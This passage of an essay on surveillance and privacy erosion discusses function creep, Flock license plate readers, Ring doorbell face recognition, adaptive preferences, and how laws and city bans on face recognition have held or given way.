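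Hartzog and colleagues call the loss of privacy "slow and irreversible" and say it is inevitable unless lawmakers confront small intrusions, which they call "nicks". They suggest that Americans would probably have rejected street cameras if the cameras had come with face recognition from the start, which may be true but can't be tested.

Whether a step can be reversed depends as much on practical matters as on attitudes. Someone must have the authority to undo it and an occasion to do so. The people burdened by the monitoring must find out about it and have some influence over whoever decides. Removal must also be affordable, and it achieves little if another supplier takes over the monitoring or other agencies have already copied the data.

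### Function creep

Function creep is the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond its original ones. *Privacy Nicks* quotes the sociologist Gary Marx on the tendency of a surveillance method "to quietly expand to new users and goals". This can happen even if nobody's opinion of surveillance changes.

Suppose three members of a nine-member city council want cameras with face recognition. Four others reject face recognition on principle. The remaining two don't mind it but think any camera network costs too much. A proposal for face recognition cameras fails six to three. The council then considers ordinary cameras, under a policy that forbids face recognition. The four who reject face recognition can accept those, and the cameras pass seven to two.

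Five years later, the supplier offers face recognition as a cheap software upgrade. The two thrifty members no longer have a reason to refuse, so the council drops its policy and buys the upgrade by five votes to four, although nobody has changed their mind. The council now has the system it first rejected, which it could not have got if the four opponents had voted against the ordinary cameras.

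The legal scholar Eugene Volokh calls this kind of process a cost-lowering slippery slope, and Hartzog and colleagues rely on it in their defense of slippery slope arguments. It is the most convincing part of that defense because it doesn't depend on the doubtful claim about people's attitudes. It also suggests a remedy, since the four opponents could have safely voted for the cameras if the ban on face recognition had been harder to repeal than an ordinary policy.

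A new use soon gains defenders. Detectives can name the cases it helped them solve, but a resident who skipped a protest because of the cameras is unlikely to come forward. Supporters had to show before the purchase that the city would be better off with cameras, but once they are installed, anyone who wants to remove them has to explain how police will manage without them. Council members considering another feature compare it with the cameras already on the street, though comparing it with the street before it had any cameras might reveal more. Emergency powers can outlast an emergency in the same way.

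Function creep counts as erosion when a new use goes ahead because the equipment is already there, as when police check airport scans for unpaid fines. It doesn't count as erosion if residents would accept the reasons for the new use.

### License plate readers

An automated license plate reader photographs passing cars, converts each plate into text and stores it with the time and place. For most of the history of the car, no town needed a law against keeping such records, because collecting them would have required an officer with a notebook on every corner. The legal scholar Harry Surden, whose work *Privacy Nicks* draws on, calls this kind of barrier a latent structural constraint. It can protect people as well as a law does, but it disappears when the equipment becomes cheap, even if nobody has voted to remove it.

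Flock Safety sells plate readers and software to police departments, local governments and private customers. The company told reporters in August 2026 that more than 5,000 communities use its products, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace*. Agencies can search data from cameras in other participating communities, so each town that joins makes the network more useful to the rest. This sharing makes function creep likely from the start, because a council that buys ten cameras to find stolen cars may also be supplying records to distant police departments for investigations its residents never discussed.

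The searches have also become broader. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said police can search Flock's cameras for keywords and people as well as plates. He added that the US Border Patrol uses AI to look for "suspicious" driving patterns in plate reader data and then pulls drivers over. Police once had to start with a particular car, but analyzing driving patterns can pick out drivers nobody suspected.

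Hartzog and colleagues noticed public resistance to plate readers but expected the devices to become as unremarkable as security cameras. The resistance grew in 2026. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group based in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped the plate-reader company Flock since 2021. About the first eight months of 2026 accounted for 165 of these, including 90 in August, roughly four times as many as in July.

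Flock replied that its new city partnerships in 2026 had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one, but did not disclose how many new customers it had. Applied to all 165 departures, that ratio would mean about 1,650 new cities in eight months, equal to almost a third of the 5,000 communities that use Flock's products. Flock may be counting fewer departures, since Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and early terminations. Both claims could still be broadly right, because the 214 places equal only about 4% of those communities and the network could keep growing while towns left at a record rate.

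Individual decisions are better evidence of whether a city can reverse a step. *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock readers in August and said it would not hire another company to replace them. In September, Albany, California, let its Flock contract run out. It also turned down a Motorola contract for fewer cameras, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026). That offer should have looked like a concession if officials had judged it against the cameras they already had. Their refusal is hard to reconcile with the idea that every accepted step becomes the new baseline.

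Larger cities followed. A San Diego council committee voted in October to end the city's Flock contract, according to KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026). The campaign site DeFlock The USA reported in *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026) that the full council had voted unanimously by mid-November to shut off the cameras. In December the council president in Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would not renew its Flock contract. Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) attributes the decision to broken public trust and unresolved privacy concerns after a year of misuse allegations.

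Complaints in the cities that dropped Flock concerned cost, data sharing between agencies, misuse by officers and, in Albany, immigration enforcement. Most were about how people used the records after the cameras were installed. Function creep gave opponents their best arguments, which suggests that it can undermine a system once people notice it. Techdirt's *Cop Shops Keep On Dropping Flock Like It’s Hot* (2026) suggests that losing customers probably led Flock to add some limits on how police use the system.

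Contracts also helped, because their expiry gives officials an occasion to reconsider. Albany and Columbus both chose to end their contracts when a term expired. New Bedford, Massachusetts, did the same, giving written notice on October 8 that it would not continue past November 12 (Bianchi, 2026, *New Bedford confirms it won't renew Flock license-plate reader contract*).

Ending a contract does not always end the monitoring at once. *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026) reports that the city of Plymouth dropped Flock three months after the company's cameras mistakenly flagged Feder's car and four police cars boxed it in. A month later, according to *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* (Feder, 2026), the hardware was still up and the company would not say when it would remove it, so the police chief unplugged the cameras.

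Secure Justice's tally cannot show how common such delays are, because it dates each entry by the vote, announcement or news report, not by when the cameras stopped operating. It also counts departures from only one company, so a city that changed suppliers would be listed alongside Tempe. Centers warns that other vendors may keep the surveillance going.

Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that cancellations could weaken Flock's network for the remaining agencies, since they will have fewer cameras to search. The network made Flock attractive as it grew, so if Hofer is right, losing cameras could speed its decline. That is unlikely while more towns are joining than leaving.

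### Doorbell cameras

Households buy doorbell cameras one at a time, without a public vote, and the manufacturer can later change what the cameras recognize and how police obtain the footage. Amazon had doorbell-camera partnerships with 400 police forces by August 2019 and with more than 2,000 police and fire departments by January 2021. For more than a year, it let police view a map showing where people had installed the doorbells.

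In January 2024, Ring withdrew a tool that police had used to request footage from owners through its Neighbors app. But in October 2025 it announced a partnership with Flock that would let agencies using Flock's software ask Ring owners for video. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) described this as a return to the kind of conduct that had earned both companies bad press.

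Amazon's partnership with Flock lasted about four months. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, Ring advertised Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for lost dogs across a neighborhood's cameras. Many viewers were alarmed, and Amazon canceled the deal that month, according to Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*. The advertisement came close to the experiment that Hartzog and colleagues could only imagine. Households had installed the cameras separately over many years, and the advertisement showed what they could do together. The reaction supports Hartzog and colleagues' view that people may reject as a whole what they have accepted piece by piece. But Amazon backed down within days, which counts against their claim that the loss is irreversible.

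But Amazon gave up only one partnership. The cameras stayed on the doors, and Ring kept working with Axon, which supplies police with body cameras. In the fall of 2026, Ring also began introducing stronger encryption that lets the owner hold the key to the footage, while Ring keeps a copy of the key for only 24 hours. Police can still ask owners for video, but Fight for the Future, usually a fierce critic, called the change a victory because it will make it much harder for police to obtain video through Ring.

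Police access to Ring footage has therefore loosened and tightened more than once since 2019, which does not look like a ratchet. But the software has gained the ability to identify people. Ring's Familiar Faces feature can store the facial biometrics of anyone who comes into view, according to Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*. The householder can then name the face. This is close to Volokh's example, because people had already bought the cameras when face recognition became available.

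By October 2026, lawyers had filed three proposed class actions over such features, one against Amazon and two against Google. The plaintiffs allege that the companies made faceprints (measurements that can identify a face) of delivery workers, neighbors and passersby without their consent. The companies say the data is protected. Despite the lawsuits, Apple announced its own doorbell with face recognition that month.

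*This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that owners can turn the feature off. A person at the door cannot, and unlike the residents of Tempe or San Diego, cannot take the matter to a council that controls the cameras. In Illinois, where the law on consent to biometric data is strictest, Amazon and Google have switched the features off. They did this through software, without removing any cameras, and could switch the features back on just as easily.

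## Whether getting used to monitoring makes it acceptable

In twenty years, every doorbell on a street might recognize faces, and couriers, neighbors and children on their way to school might know this and give it no more thought than being seen from a window. It would then be hard to say who had a complaint. *Privacy Nicks* cites a January 2010 *Guardian* report in which Facebook's founder said that privacy was no longer a social norm. If he was right, a company that shared more of its users' information was only following a change in their attitudes.

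The argument that monitoring becomes acceptable once people are used to it has three premises: privacy norms are conventions, conventions change, and a practice wrongs nobody if nobody minds it. The conclusion follows if all three are true.

### Conventions and what they are for

The first premise is largely right. Nissenbaum, whose theory ties privacy to the norms of each setting, agrees that these norms vary between cultures and periods, and that many emerged without anyone setting them. Americans tell the tax authorities what they earn but don't ask their coworkers about their salaries.

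Some conventions are arbitrary, though, while others serve a purpose. A country could switch from driving on the right to driving on the left and lose nothing once everyone had adjusted. The secret ballot is also a convention, but it stops a landlord or an employer from checking how someone voted. Getting used to voting in the open would not restore that protection. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) argues that the secret ballot protects democracy as well as the individual voter, because elections are supposed to register citizens' own preferences.

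Conventions change, often for the better. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, gives the example of the contraceptive pill, which may have helped change sexual morality. He also says that with a problem like climate change, the greater danger may be that norms change too slowly. So the fact that people once disapproved of a practice is not an objection to it.

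It matters, however, who changes people's expectations. While the White House was preparing the privacy principles it published in 2012, Google argued that new internet services drive "equally rapid shifts in consumer expectations and preferences," and that privacy rules should adapt to them in real time. Nissenbaum points out that on this view the services shape consumers' expectations rather than respond to them. The circularity problem then arises outside court too, because a company could defend a product by citing expectations that the product had created.

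The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is false as stated. Someone who secretly films a hotel guest wrongs the guest, even if the guest never finds out and so never minds. A defender can repair the premise by saying that a practice wrongs nobody if nobody *would* mind it, knowing the facts. Few real practices meet that condition. Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, described "growing awareness as well as resentment" of the recording of everyday transactions when it was already routine. The surveys covering 30 years found little sign that disapproval of familiar police methods had faded. But on the imaginary street everyone knows the facts and nobody objects, so a reply to the argument has to address that case.

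### Approval without a way out

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference, one that shifts without the person noticing to fit what they can get. The fox sincerely no longer wants the grapes, but its opinion is no evidence of how they taste.

Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see their situation differently. Nussbaum concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well people live, and that it is better to ask what they are able to do and be, which she called their capabilities.

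Something similar may happen with monitoring. *Privacy Nicks* discusses people who dislike how Facebook treats their information but stay because their friends are there and few popular alternatives exist. Because it is uncomfortable to keep doing something they disapprove of, they may persuade themselves that privacy is overrated, or that it is already gone and they might as well enjoy the service. These people are no longer resigned, since a resigned user still thinks the company should behave differently. They sincerely approve of what the company does, but they came to approve of it because leaving was hard.

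Approval may also grow without any such discomfort. Psychologists have found a "mere exposure effect," in which people come to like something more just from encountering it repeatedly. If this applies to cameras, residents would grow to like whatever system they lived with, and their approval would be no evidence that the system was good.

*Privacy Nicks* concedes that nobody knows whether routine surveillance makes people favor it, how common the effect is, or how deep it goes. Studies that could settle this would have to follow people for years. The objection therefore doesn't establish that anyone approves of monitoring because they have gotten used to it, only that their approval can't settle whether monitoring is acceptable until someone has ruled out that explanation.

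Elster suggested identifying adaptive preferences by what happens when the missing option becomes available. They tend to reverse, whereas preferences formed through learning and experience tend to last. Suppose a law gave passersby an easy way to stop the doorbells from recognizing them. If most people used it within a month, their earlier indifference would look like an adaptive preference.

### Costs that fall on other people

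"Nobody minds" usually means that most people don't. *Privacy Nicks* argues that surveillance disproportionately harms people the majority seldom think about, including people of color and LGBTQ people. A householder who likes to know who called while she was out gives up almost nothing, but a teenager visiting a boyfriend his parents have forbidden him to see could lose a great deal, and he is unlikely to stop minding being identified at the door. One step in Nissenbaum's method for judging a new practice is to ask who benefits and who bears the burdens. A poll of the whole street would not show this, because it would average the two groups together.

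The loss of privacy may also harm people born later. *Privacy Nicks* calls it a problem of justice between generations. Children who grow up around doorbell cameras have never known a street without them, so they have nothing to compare it with. It would be strange to treat their silence as consent when nobody gave them a choice.

Privacy may also support things that are valuable regardless of how anyone feels. The legal scholar Neil Richards, quoted in *Privacy Nicks*, argues that people avoid controversial or unusual ideas when they are watched. Another legal scholar, Julie Cohen, argues that people need breathing room to work out who they are, and that self-government depends on citizens who have had it. People could lose these benefits without noticing. For example, someone who stays away from a political meeting does not miss the opinion she might have formed there, and neither do her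 neighbors.

The secret ballot shows how people can lose their privacy because others willingly give up theirs. If workers may show their completed ballots to their employer, those who voted for the employer's candidate may gladly do so. The employer can then guess how the others voted, and they must either show their ballots too or put up with the suspicion. An insurer's discount for drivers who accept a tracking device could have the same effect. Once the careful drivers have signed up, the insurer may suspect that those who refuse drive carelessly.

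The argument that monitoring weakens democratic resistance is stronger than the evidence for it. *Privacy Nicks* warns of a "death spiral" in which people under surveillance lose the ability to oppose it. But in some cities, people who had been living with Flock's license plate readers objected and got the city to drop them. The prediction seems more plausible where the authorities punish their critics.

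### Paternalism and the Kodak

A defender of the argument from acceptance can reply that this criticism is paternalistic. If a man says he is glad that his phone shares his location with his family, it is insulting to tell him that he has merely been worn down. The charge is also impossible to refute, because the critic can explain away any approval, however sincere. Besides, everyone forms preferences within limits. People love the towns they grew up in, and someone who loses his hearing may come to value things he had never considered. Nobody should dismiss these attachments as false.

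The reply is a good reason not to overrule people about their own lives, but the argument still fails. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and much monitoring is aimed at other people. A householder may approve of her doorbell camera, but the courier it records can still object. Where people do accept being monitored themselves, a critic can ask for a way to opt out instead of a ban. Nussbaum similarly held that a government should make sure people are able to eat but should not force them to. Someone who chooses to fast has the option of eating, which a starving person lacks. In the same way, people can have the option of keeping their location private and still be free to share it. The secret ballot is an exception, because a voter who chooses to reveal a vote exposes the others.

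Amateur photography is a difficult case for theories of erosion. In 1888 George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a camera simple enough for amateurs to carry and use. Two years later the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published an article that called for a legal right to privacy and named "instantaneous photographs" among the threats. Today most people accept that they will appear in the background of strangers' vacation pictures, and familiarity probably did more than any argument to bring this about. A theory of erosion that has to treat this acceptance as a moral disaster is flawed.

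A norm that loosens through mere exposure can still end up being sensible. People can give decent reasons for tolerating snapshots, since families want pictures and only a handful of people would see a stranger in the corner of one pasted into an album. But getting used to cameras did not lead people to accept every use of a photograph. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait had appeared in advertisements for flour without her consent. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the state legislature prohibited advertisers from using people's pictures without written permission.

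The question of whether snapshots are harmless is also still open. The people who now call them harmless grew up with cameras, so their opinion may be a product of habit. Snapshots can now be used in a way that nobody who put up with the Kodak in 1900 agreed to. Clearview AI gathered billions of photos from the internet for its face search tool, which made it possible to identify someone in the background of a picture.

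### The presumption in favor of established norms

If feelings are unreliable, we can instead trust norms that have lasted, as the theory of contextual integrity initially does. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) calls the theory at this stage "inherently conservative" because it flags any departure from entrenched practice as a problem. A new practice can overcome the presumption against it only if someone shows that it is morally superior to the entrenched one.

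The presumption in favor of entrenched norms can come to protect monitoring as it becomes routine. In 2010 few front doors recorded the sidewalk, so the presumption counted against a company that wanted to sell cameras that did. If every door records it by 2040, the presumption will favor the cameras, and a resident who wants them gone will have to prove that the old, unrecorded street was morally superior. This can happen through the passage of time alone, even if the cameras are no better, which is why Diamantis expects companies to win by moving slowly.

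Nissenbaum acknowledges some critics' complaint that norms are often arrangements that suit the powerful rather than fair compromises. Van de Poel makes the same point about long-lasting norms. If the critics are right, the presumption can protect an injustice from the beginning, without any drift.

The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposed in 2023 that the presumption should vary in strength. The older a norm is, the more reason there is to think it serves an important purpose and that society has dealt with its side effects. Newer norms, and norms whose surroundings have changed a great deal, deserve less deference. O'Neill recommends looking into a practice's origins, since people mistake some fairly recent practices, such as photography, for traditional ones. Under this approach, doorbell cameras would get little protection today, while medical confidentiality, which doctors have sworn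 to keep for centuries, would get a lot.

This helps with recent changes, but it mainly delays the problem, because new practices eventually become old. O'Neill also allows for caution about changing recent things that are already closely connected to everything else, such as the internet. A company that embedded its monitoring quickly enough could argue that it deserves the same caution.

Nissenbaum answers that the presumption is only a starting point, and that interests, values and the purposes of the setting decide the matter. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum adds that an evaluator can describe a flow of information and judge it directly, without comparing it to an older practice. The judgment then doesn't depend on a baseline that shifts as practices change. If patients hide symptoms because their employers can see their records, the sharing defeats the purpose of medicine, even if it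 has gone on for thirty years. If patients became so used to it that they stopped hiding things, this objection would weaken, but it would still be unfair for employers to turn away applicants who had been ill.

People can also disagree about what a setting is for. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, where borrowing records are confidential. Diamantis replies that Google would probably describe its users as customers, or as a product it offers to advertisers. The comparison could also reduce privacy. Diamantis had to show a driver's license to get a library card, so a judge who took the comparison seriously might let Google demand identification from everyone who runs a search.

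Nissenbaum tries to rule out Google's description by insisting that the relevant context is a part of social life, such as education or health care, and never a company's business model. Otherwise a company could choose any purpose that suited it and claim to have respected the context. That seems right, but the argument works best where people broadly agree on a place's purpose, as they do about clinics and polling stations. Nissenbaum observes that detailed norms govern courts and hospitals, while shopping malls and informal gatherings have far fewer. The purpose of a sidewalk is even less clear, so appealing to purposes helps least on the street with the doorbell cameras.

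### Three tests for erosion

Neither approval nor age can show by itself whether a loosening was erosion. Three questions about how the change happened get closer:

1. Would the people observed have accepted the end state if someone had offered it to them at the start, with an honest account of its benefits and costs?
2. Could they refuse, at a price they could reasonably be expected to pay?
3. Would they endorse the change now, knowing how it came about?

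The first question identifies monitoring that could only have been introduced in small steps. It can also give false positives, because people sometimes fear things that turn out well. For example, many people in 1890 would presumably have rejected a world in which everyone carried a camera.

The second question is whether people's acquiescence is evidence that monitoring is acceptable. Hartzog, in *What is Privacy?*, describes users who have "no practical alternative to clicking the 'I Agree' button," and their clicks show very little. What matters is whether the people being observed could refuse, rather than whether the person who bought the device could. A practice that people can't refuse may still be acceptable, as mandatory tax returns are, but it needs a justification other than their compliance.

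The third question is closest to the definition of erosion. *Privacy Nicks* draws on earlier work by Selinger and Judy Rhee, who argue that people often form beliefs about surveillance for no good reason. Someone who learns that her approval came from familiarity can ask herself whether she still has a reason to approve. Researchers could try this by telling half of a group how a system grew, then comparing approval in the two halves. They would need to ask again some months later, because people tend to repeat what they have just read. Even then, respondents may already have adapted, so their approval counts for more if they were also free to refuse.

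*Privacy Nicks* gives a fairly clear example, an imaginary school that begins with fitness trackers in gym class. The school then monitors brain activity to see whether pupils are paying attention, and test scores improve. Later it gives pupils comprehensive brain scans and feeds the results into software that personalizes their lessons. Some real schools in America and China have already tried a headband, sold by a company called BrainCo, that is supposed to detect concentration.

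Parents who agreed to step counters would probably have refused the brain scans if the school had proposed them on the first day. *Privacy Nicks* cites a 2019 report in *Quartz* of a backlash in China against the headband, which does much less than the scans. A ten-year-old can't refuse, and changing schools doesn't help once the other schools have copied the program. On the third test, better scores are a real reason for the change, and an open debate might have persuaded some parents, but the school never held one. If parents who learned this history would no longer support the scans, the loosening is erosion even though the scores went up.

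The apps that governments introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic are harder to classify. *Privacy Nicks* raises the concern that people gave up information they would normally have withheld, and that the technology could become a permanent part of life. Canada's app, COVID Alert, was among the less intrusive ones. Nearby phones exchanged random codes by Bluetooth without recording their location. A user who tested positive could choose to warn people whose phones had been near theirs.

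At first, COVID Alert does well on the tests, and people's acceptance of it looks like the result of persuasion. Many people would have accepted such a system with a full explanation, and many did. Nobody had to install it, although an app like this would fail the second test wherever an employer required it. The reason for it was public and urgent, so people could endorse the change knowing exactly how it had come about.

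The answer depends on the period. The app's warnings relied on laboratory tests, but the government kept it running after most of the public could no longer get one. In April 2022 the writer Bianca Wylie complained in the *Toronto Star* that officials had not said when they would shut it down. By then the original reason for the app had largely gone, and it remained mainly because it already existed. That period was a small step toward eroding the limits on monitoring, and it ended when the government retired the app in June 2022.

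Experience with COVID Alert may have made Canadians readier to accept the next health app, either because they got used to this one or because they saw that it collected little data and was shut down. Both would produce the same approval in a survey. To tell them apart, researchers could describe a new app that collects far more data and has no end date. People who had learned from COVID Alert should object to these differences, while people who had merely got used to it might not notice them.

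## Laws, bans and designs that held, and those that gave way

If people can come to approve of monitoring out of habit, limits that depend on their approval will tend to loosen as devices spread. Some limits depend instead on an anchor, which is a law, institution or design that holds a monitoring norm in place while the capability spreads. An anchor can be judged by what it depends on, what pressure it faced, whether it held, and what its drawbacks were. The pressure matters because a rule's survival is weak evidence of its strength if nobody wanted to break it.

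### Laws that name an act

American police tapped telephones for decades before Congress effectively restricted the practice, and its first attempt failed. In 1934, six years after the Supreme Court allowed warrantless wiretapping in *Olmstead*, Congress made it a crime to intercept a call and divulge its contents. The Court applied the law to federal agents and kept their wiretap evidence out of trials. The Justice Department, which was also responsible for prosecuting violations, argued that the law banned only interception and disclosure together, so agents could listen as long as nobody told anyone outside the government what they heard.

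The Wiretap Act of 1968 was much harder to get around. It forbids anyone, including the police, to intercept a conversation with a device unless one of the speakers consents. Police can get permission from a judge, but only for listed crimes, and they must explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. They must try not to record irrelevant talk and eventually notify the people named in the order. Victims can sue, judges must exclude illegally recorded calls from evidence, and the federal courts publish the number of orders every year.

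Recording equipment has since become almost free, yet judges approve only a few thousand wiretaps a year. The 1968 Act held partly because it was a compromise that gave police a reason to obey it. The 1934 law had kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials altogether, but the 1968 Act let prosecutors use it if officers followed the procedure.

The wording still left gaps. Congress wrote the Act to cover voice communications and had to amend it in 1986 to cover email and other data in transit. It does not cover silent video, which is one reason it did not help Travis Tuggle.

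Federal law lets one participant record a conversation secretly, but about a dozen states, including California, require everyone in a private conversation to agree. These rules remain in force even though nearly everyone now carries a smartphone that can record. Companies adapted by announcing that a call may be recorded and treating callers who stay on the line as having agreed, so customers know about the recording but can't easily avoid it. Prosecutors in Illinois used the state's rule to charge people with felonies for recording police officers at work. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down that law in 2014, and legislators replaced it the same year with one that covers only private conversations.

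The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 met less resistance. By common estimates, private employers in the 1980s gave around two million lie detector tests a year, many to job applicants who weren't suspected of anything. The Act stopped most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a test. Congress defined a lie detector largely by its purpose of supporting an opinion about whether someone is honest, so the law also covers voice stress analyzers.

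Routine polygraph screening largely disappeared from private workplaces and has not returned. But a 1983 study for Congress had found little evidence that the tests worked on job applicants, and employers could switch to written honesty questionnaires, which the Act doesn't cover. Congress also exempted government agencies, some of which still rely heavily on the polygraph. Defining a lie detector by its purpose may prove more durable than listing machines. In 2024 a federal judge in Massachusetts let a job applicant pursue a claim against CVS under the state's lie detector law. The applicant alleged that software had analyzed video interviews for signs of honesty.

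### Illinois and the price of a faceprint

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that had collected shoppers' fingerprints for payments went bankrupt and customers wondered who would get the data. The Act covers data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. A company must say what it is collecting and why, and get written permission first. According to WBHM's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void*, most states instead let people agree by ticking a box on terms that hardly anyone reads.

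People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks these rules negligently, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that they don't have to prove any injury beyond the violation itself. The ruling removes one of the main reasons small intrusions escape American privacy law.

Facebook used to make face templates from users' photos to suggest whom to tag. Illinois users sued in 2015, and the company paid $650 million to settle. In November 2021 it announced it would shut the system down worldwide and delete the templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason. The company has since worked on face recognition for camera glasses.

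In 2022, Clearview AI settled a case under the same law by agreeing not to sell access to its face database to most private companies and individuals nationwide. It could still sell to police outside Illinois. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so a second settlement, approved in 2025, gave people whose photos it had collected a claim on part of the company's value. Those people now stand to gain if Clearview grows. According to TechSpot's *A growing number of states are restricting corporate use of facial recognition*, the law also has little effect on companies abroad, such as PimEyes, which lets users search the web for a face.

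Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, who first brought a case under it in 2022. That case, against Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, so the law was evidently strong enough to be worth using. In the thirteen years it went unused, private lawyers in Illinois were suing companies of every size. TechSpot reports that only a handful of states allow such private lawsuits, and that privacy advocates say the technology industry has strongly opposed them.

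The lawsuits also made the Illinois law expensive for ordinary employers, many of whom used fingerprint scanners as time clocks. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the hamburger chain White Castle could be liable for every scan of a worker's finger, which the company estimated might cost it more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that legislators look at the problem, and in August 2024 they limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method and confirmed that an electronic signature counts as written permission.

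The amendment weakened the penalty but kept the duty to ask permission. This doesn't look like erosion, because legislators acted openly and were responding to the size of the damages, not to people having grown used to scanners. Amazon and Google still turn off face recognition on their doorbells in Illinois.

### City bans on face recognition

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. By the end of 2020 roughly 18 cities had banned police from using it, and five more did so in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. No city added a ban in 2022 or the first half of 2023.

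Banning a technology is awkward once it is built into everyday products. Within months of San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, officials realized that city-issued iPhones violated it, because the phones could unlock by recognizing their owner's face. The Board of Supervisors amended the ban so that employees could keep the phones but not use the feature.

The ban also covers information that someone else obtains with face recognition, so it should have stopped police from asking other agencies to run searches for them. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*, drawing on a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that San Francisco police made five such requests after 2019, none of which produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, made at least 13. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024)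 reports that Secure Justice, the group that tracks Flock cancellations, sued San Francisco that year over what it called repeated violations.

Five requests over several years is very few for a large police department, so the ban probably reduced the practice greatly. But outsiders can count only the requests that left a record. San Francisco's former district attorney Chesa Boudin said that police were "using it but not saying they are using it," as quoted in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The ban was still in force in October 2025, although one city supervisor wanted to change the broader surveillance law that contains it, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025).

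New Orleans passed its ban on face recognition in 2020. Reports of homicide over two years rose 67% from the two years before, and the police superintendent asked the council to repeal the ban, according to Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022). In July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request face recognition searches when investigating violent crimes, Police Magazine (2022) reported. At about the same time, Virginia dropped its prohibition on local police use a year after approving it, and Vermont made an exception to its ban for investigating child sex crimes.

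The New Orleans council had still not allowed police to scan crowds when Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, added live face recognition to its private camera network in 2022. Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes more than 5,000 cameras on private property, about 200 of which compare passing faces with lists of about 250 people. When a camera found a match, officers with the group's app got an alert and a location, according to The Marshall Project (2025).

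Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025 because they might violate city law. Lagarde kept sending the police tips he called "unsolicited". *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde suspects' photos that November. When a researcher complained, the police department dismissed the complaints, saying these requests did not count as using face recognition. On that reading, the law restricts only officers who run the software themselves.

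The council neither approved the arrangement nor stopped it, and the private system kept running. A member proposed rules for working with private networks but withdrew them in August 2025, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Officials also discussed building a city system. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said the idea stalled partly because people feared that federal or state agencies would take the system over, a form of function creep.

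Supporters of the network point to the drawbacks of limiting it. In May 2025, after ten inmates escaped from a local jail, Project NOLA's cameras identified two of them in the French Quarter within minutes of the alert, according to the Metropolitan Crime Commission. Police caught both quickly. A few successes do not show how many fugitives officers would have missed without the cameras, but any effective ban would probably cause some delay in finding dangerous people.

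Live face recognition has remained rare in other American cities, although most have no law against it. In 2001 police in Tampa, Florida, tried it on a busy street. The system made many errors and never identified anyone in the police database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on, because officials realized how much opposition it would cause. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, attributes 25 years of restraint to experiences like these. For much of that time the technology also worked poorly, so the restraint has faced a serious test only recently.

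Public anger can also produce a ban quickly. In February 2026, more than 60 Milwaukee residents attended a hearing on face recognition, where commissioners learned that police were still using it while drafting a policy on its use. The police chief banned it less than 24 hours later. But Holmes (2026) notes in *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* that the department will keep working on the policy. The chief issued the ban by directive and could withdraw it the same way.

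State legislators have mostly set conditions on police use of facial recognition rather than banning it. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counted fifteen states that limited police use by the end of 2024 and found that the safeguards were getting stronger. Montana and Utah require warrants for most police uses, and Maryland allows searches only for serious crimes, according to ID Tech Wire's *States Advance Facial Recognition Laws Amid Absence of U.S. Federal Regulation* (2025). The retreat from complete bans was not a general loosening, because police in most states had faced no specific limit before.

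### Europe's prohibitions

The European Union's AI Act combines bans with conditions. Since February 2025 it has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or camera footage, as Clearview did. It also bars employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

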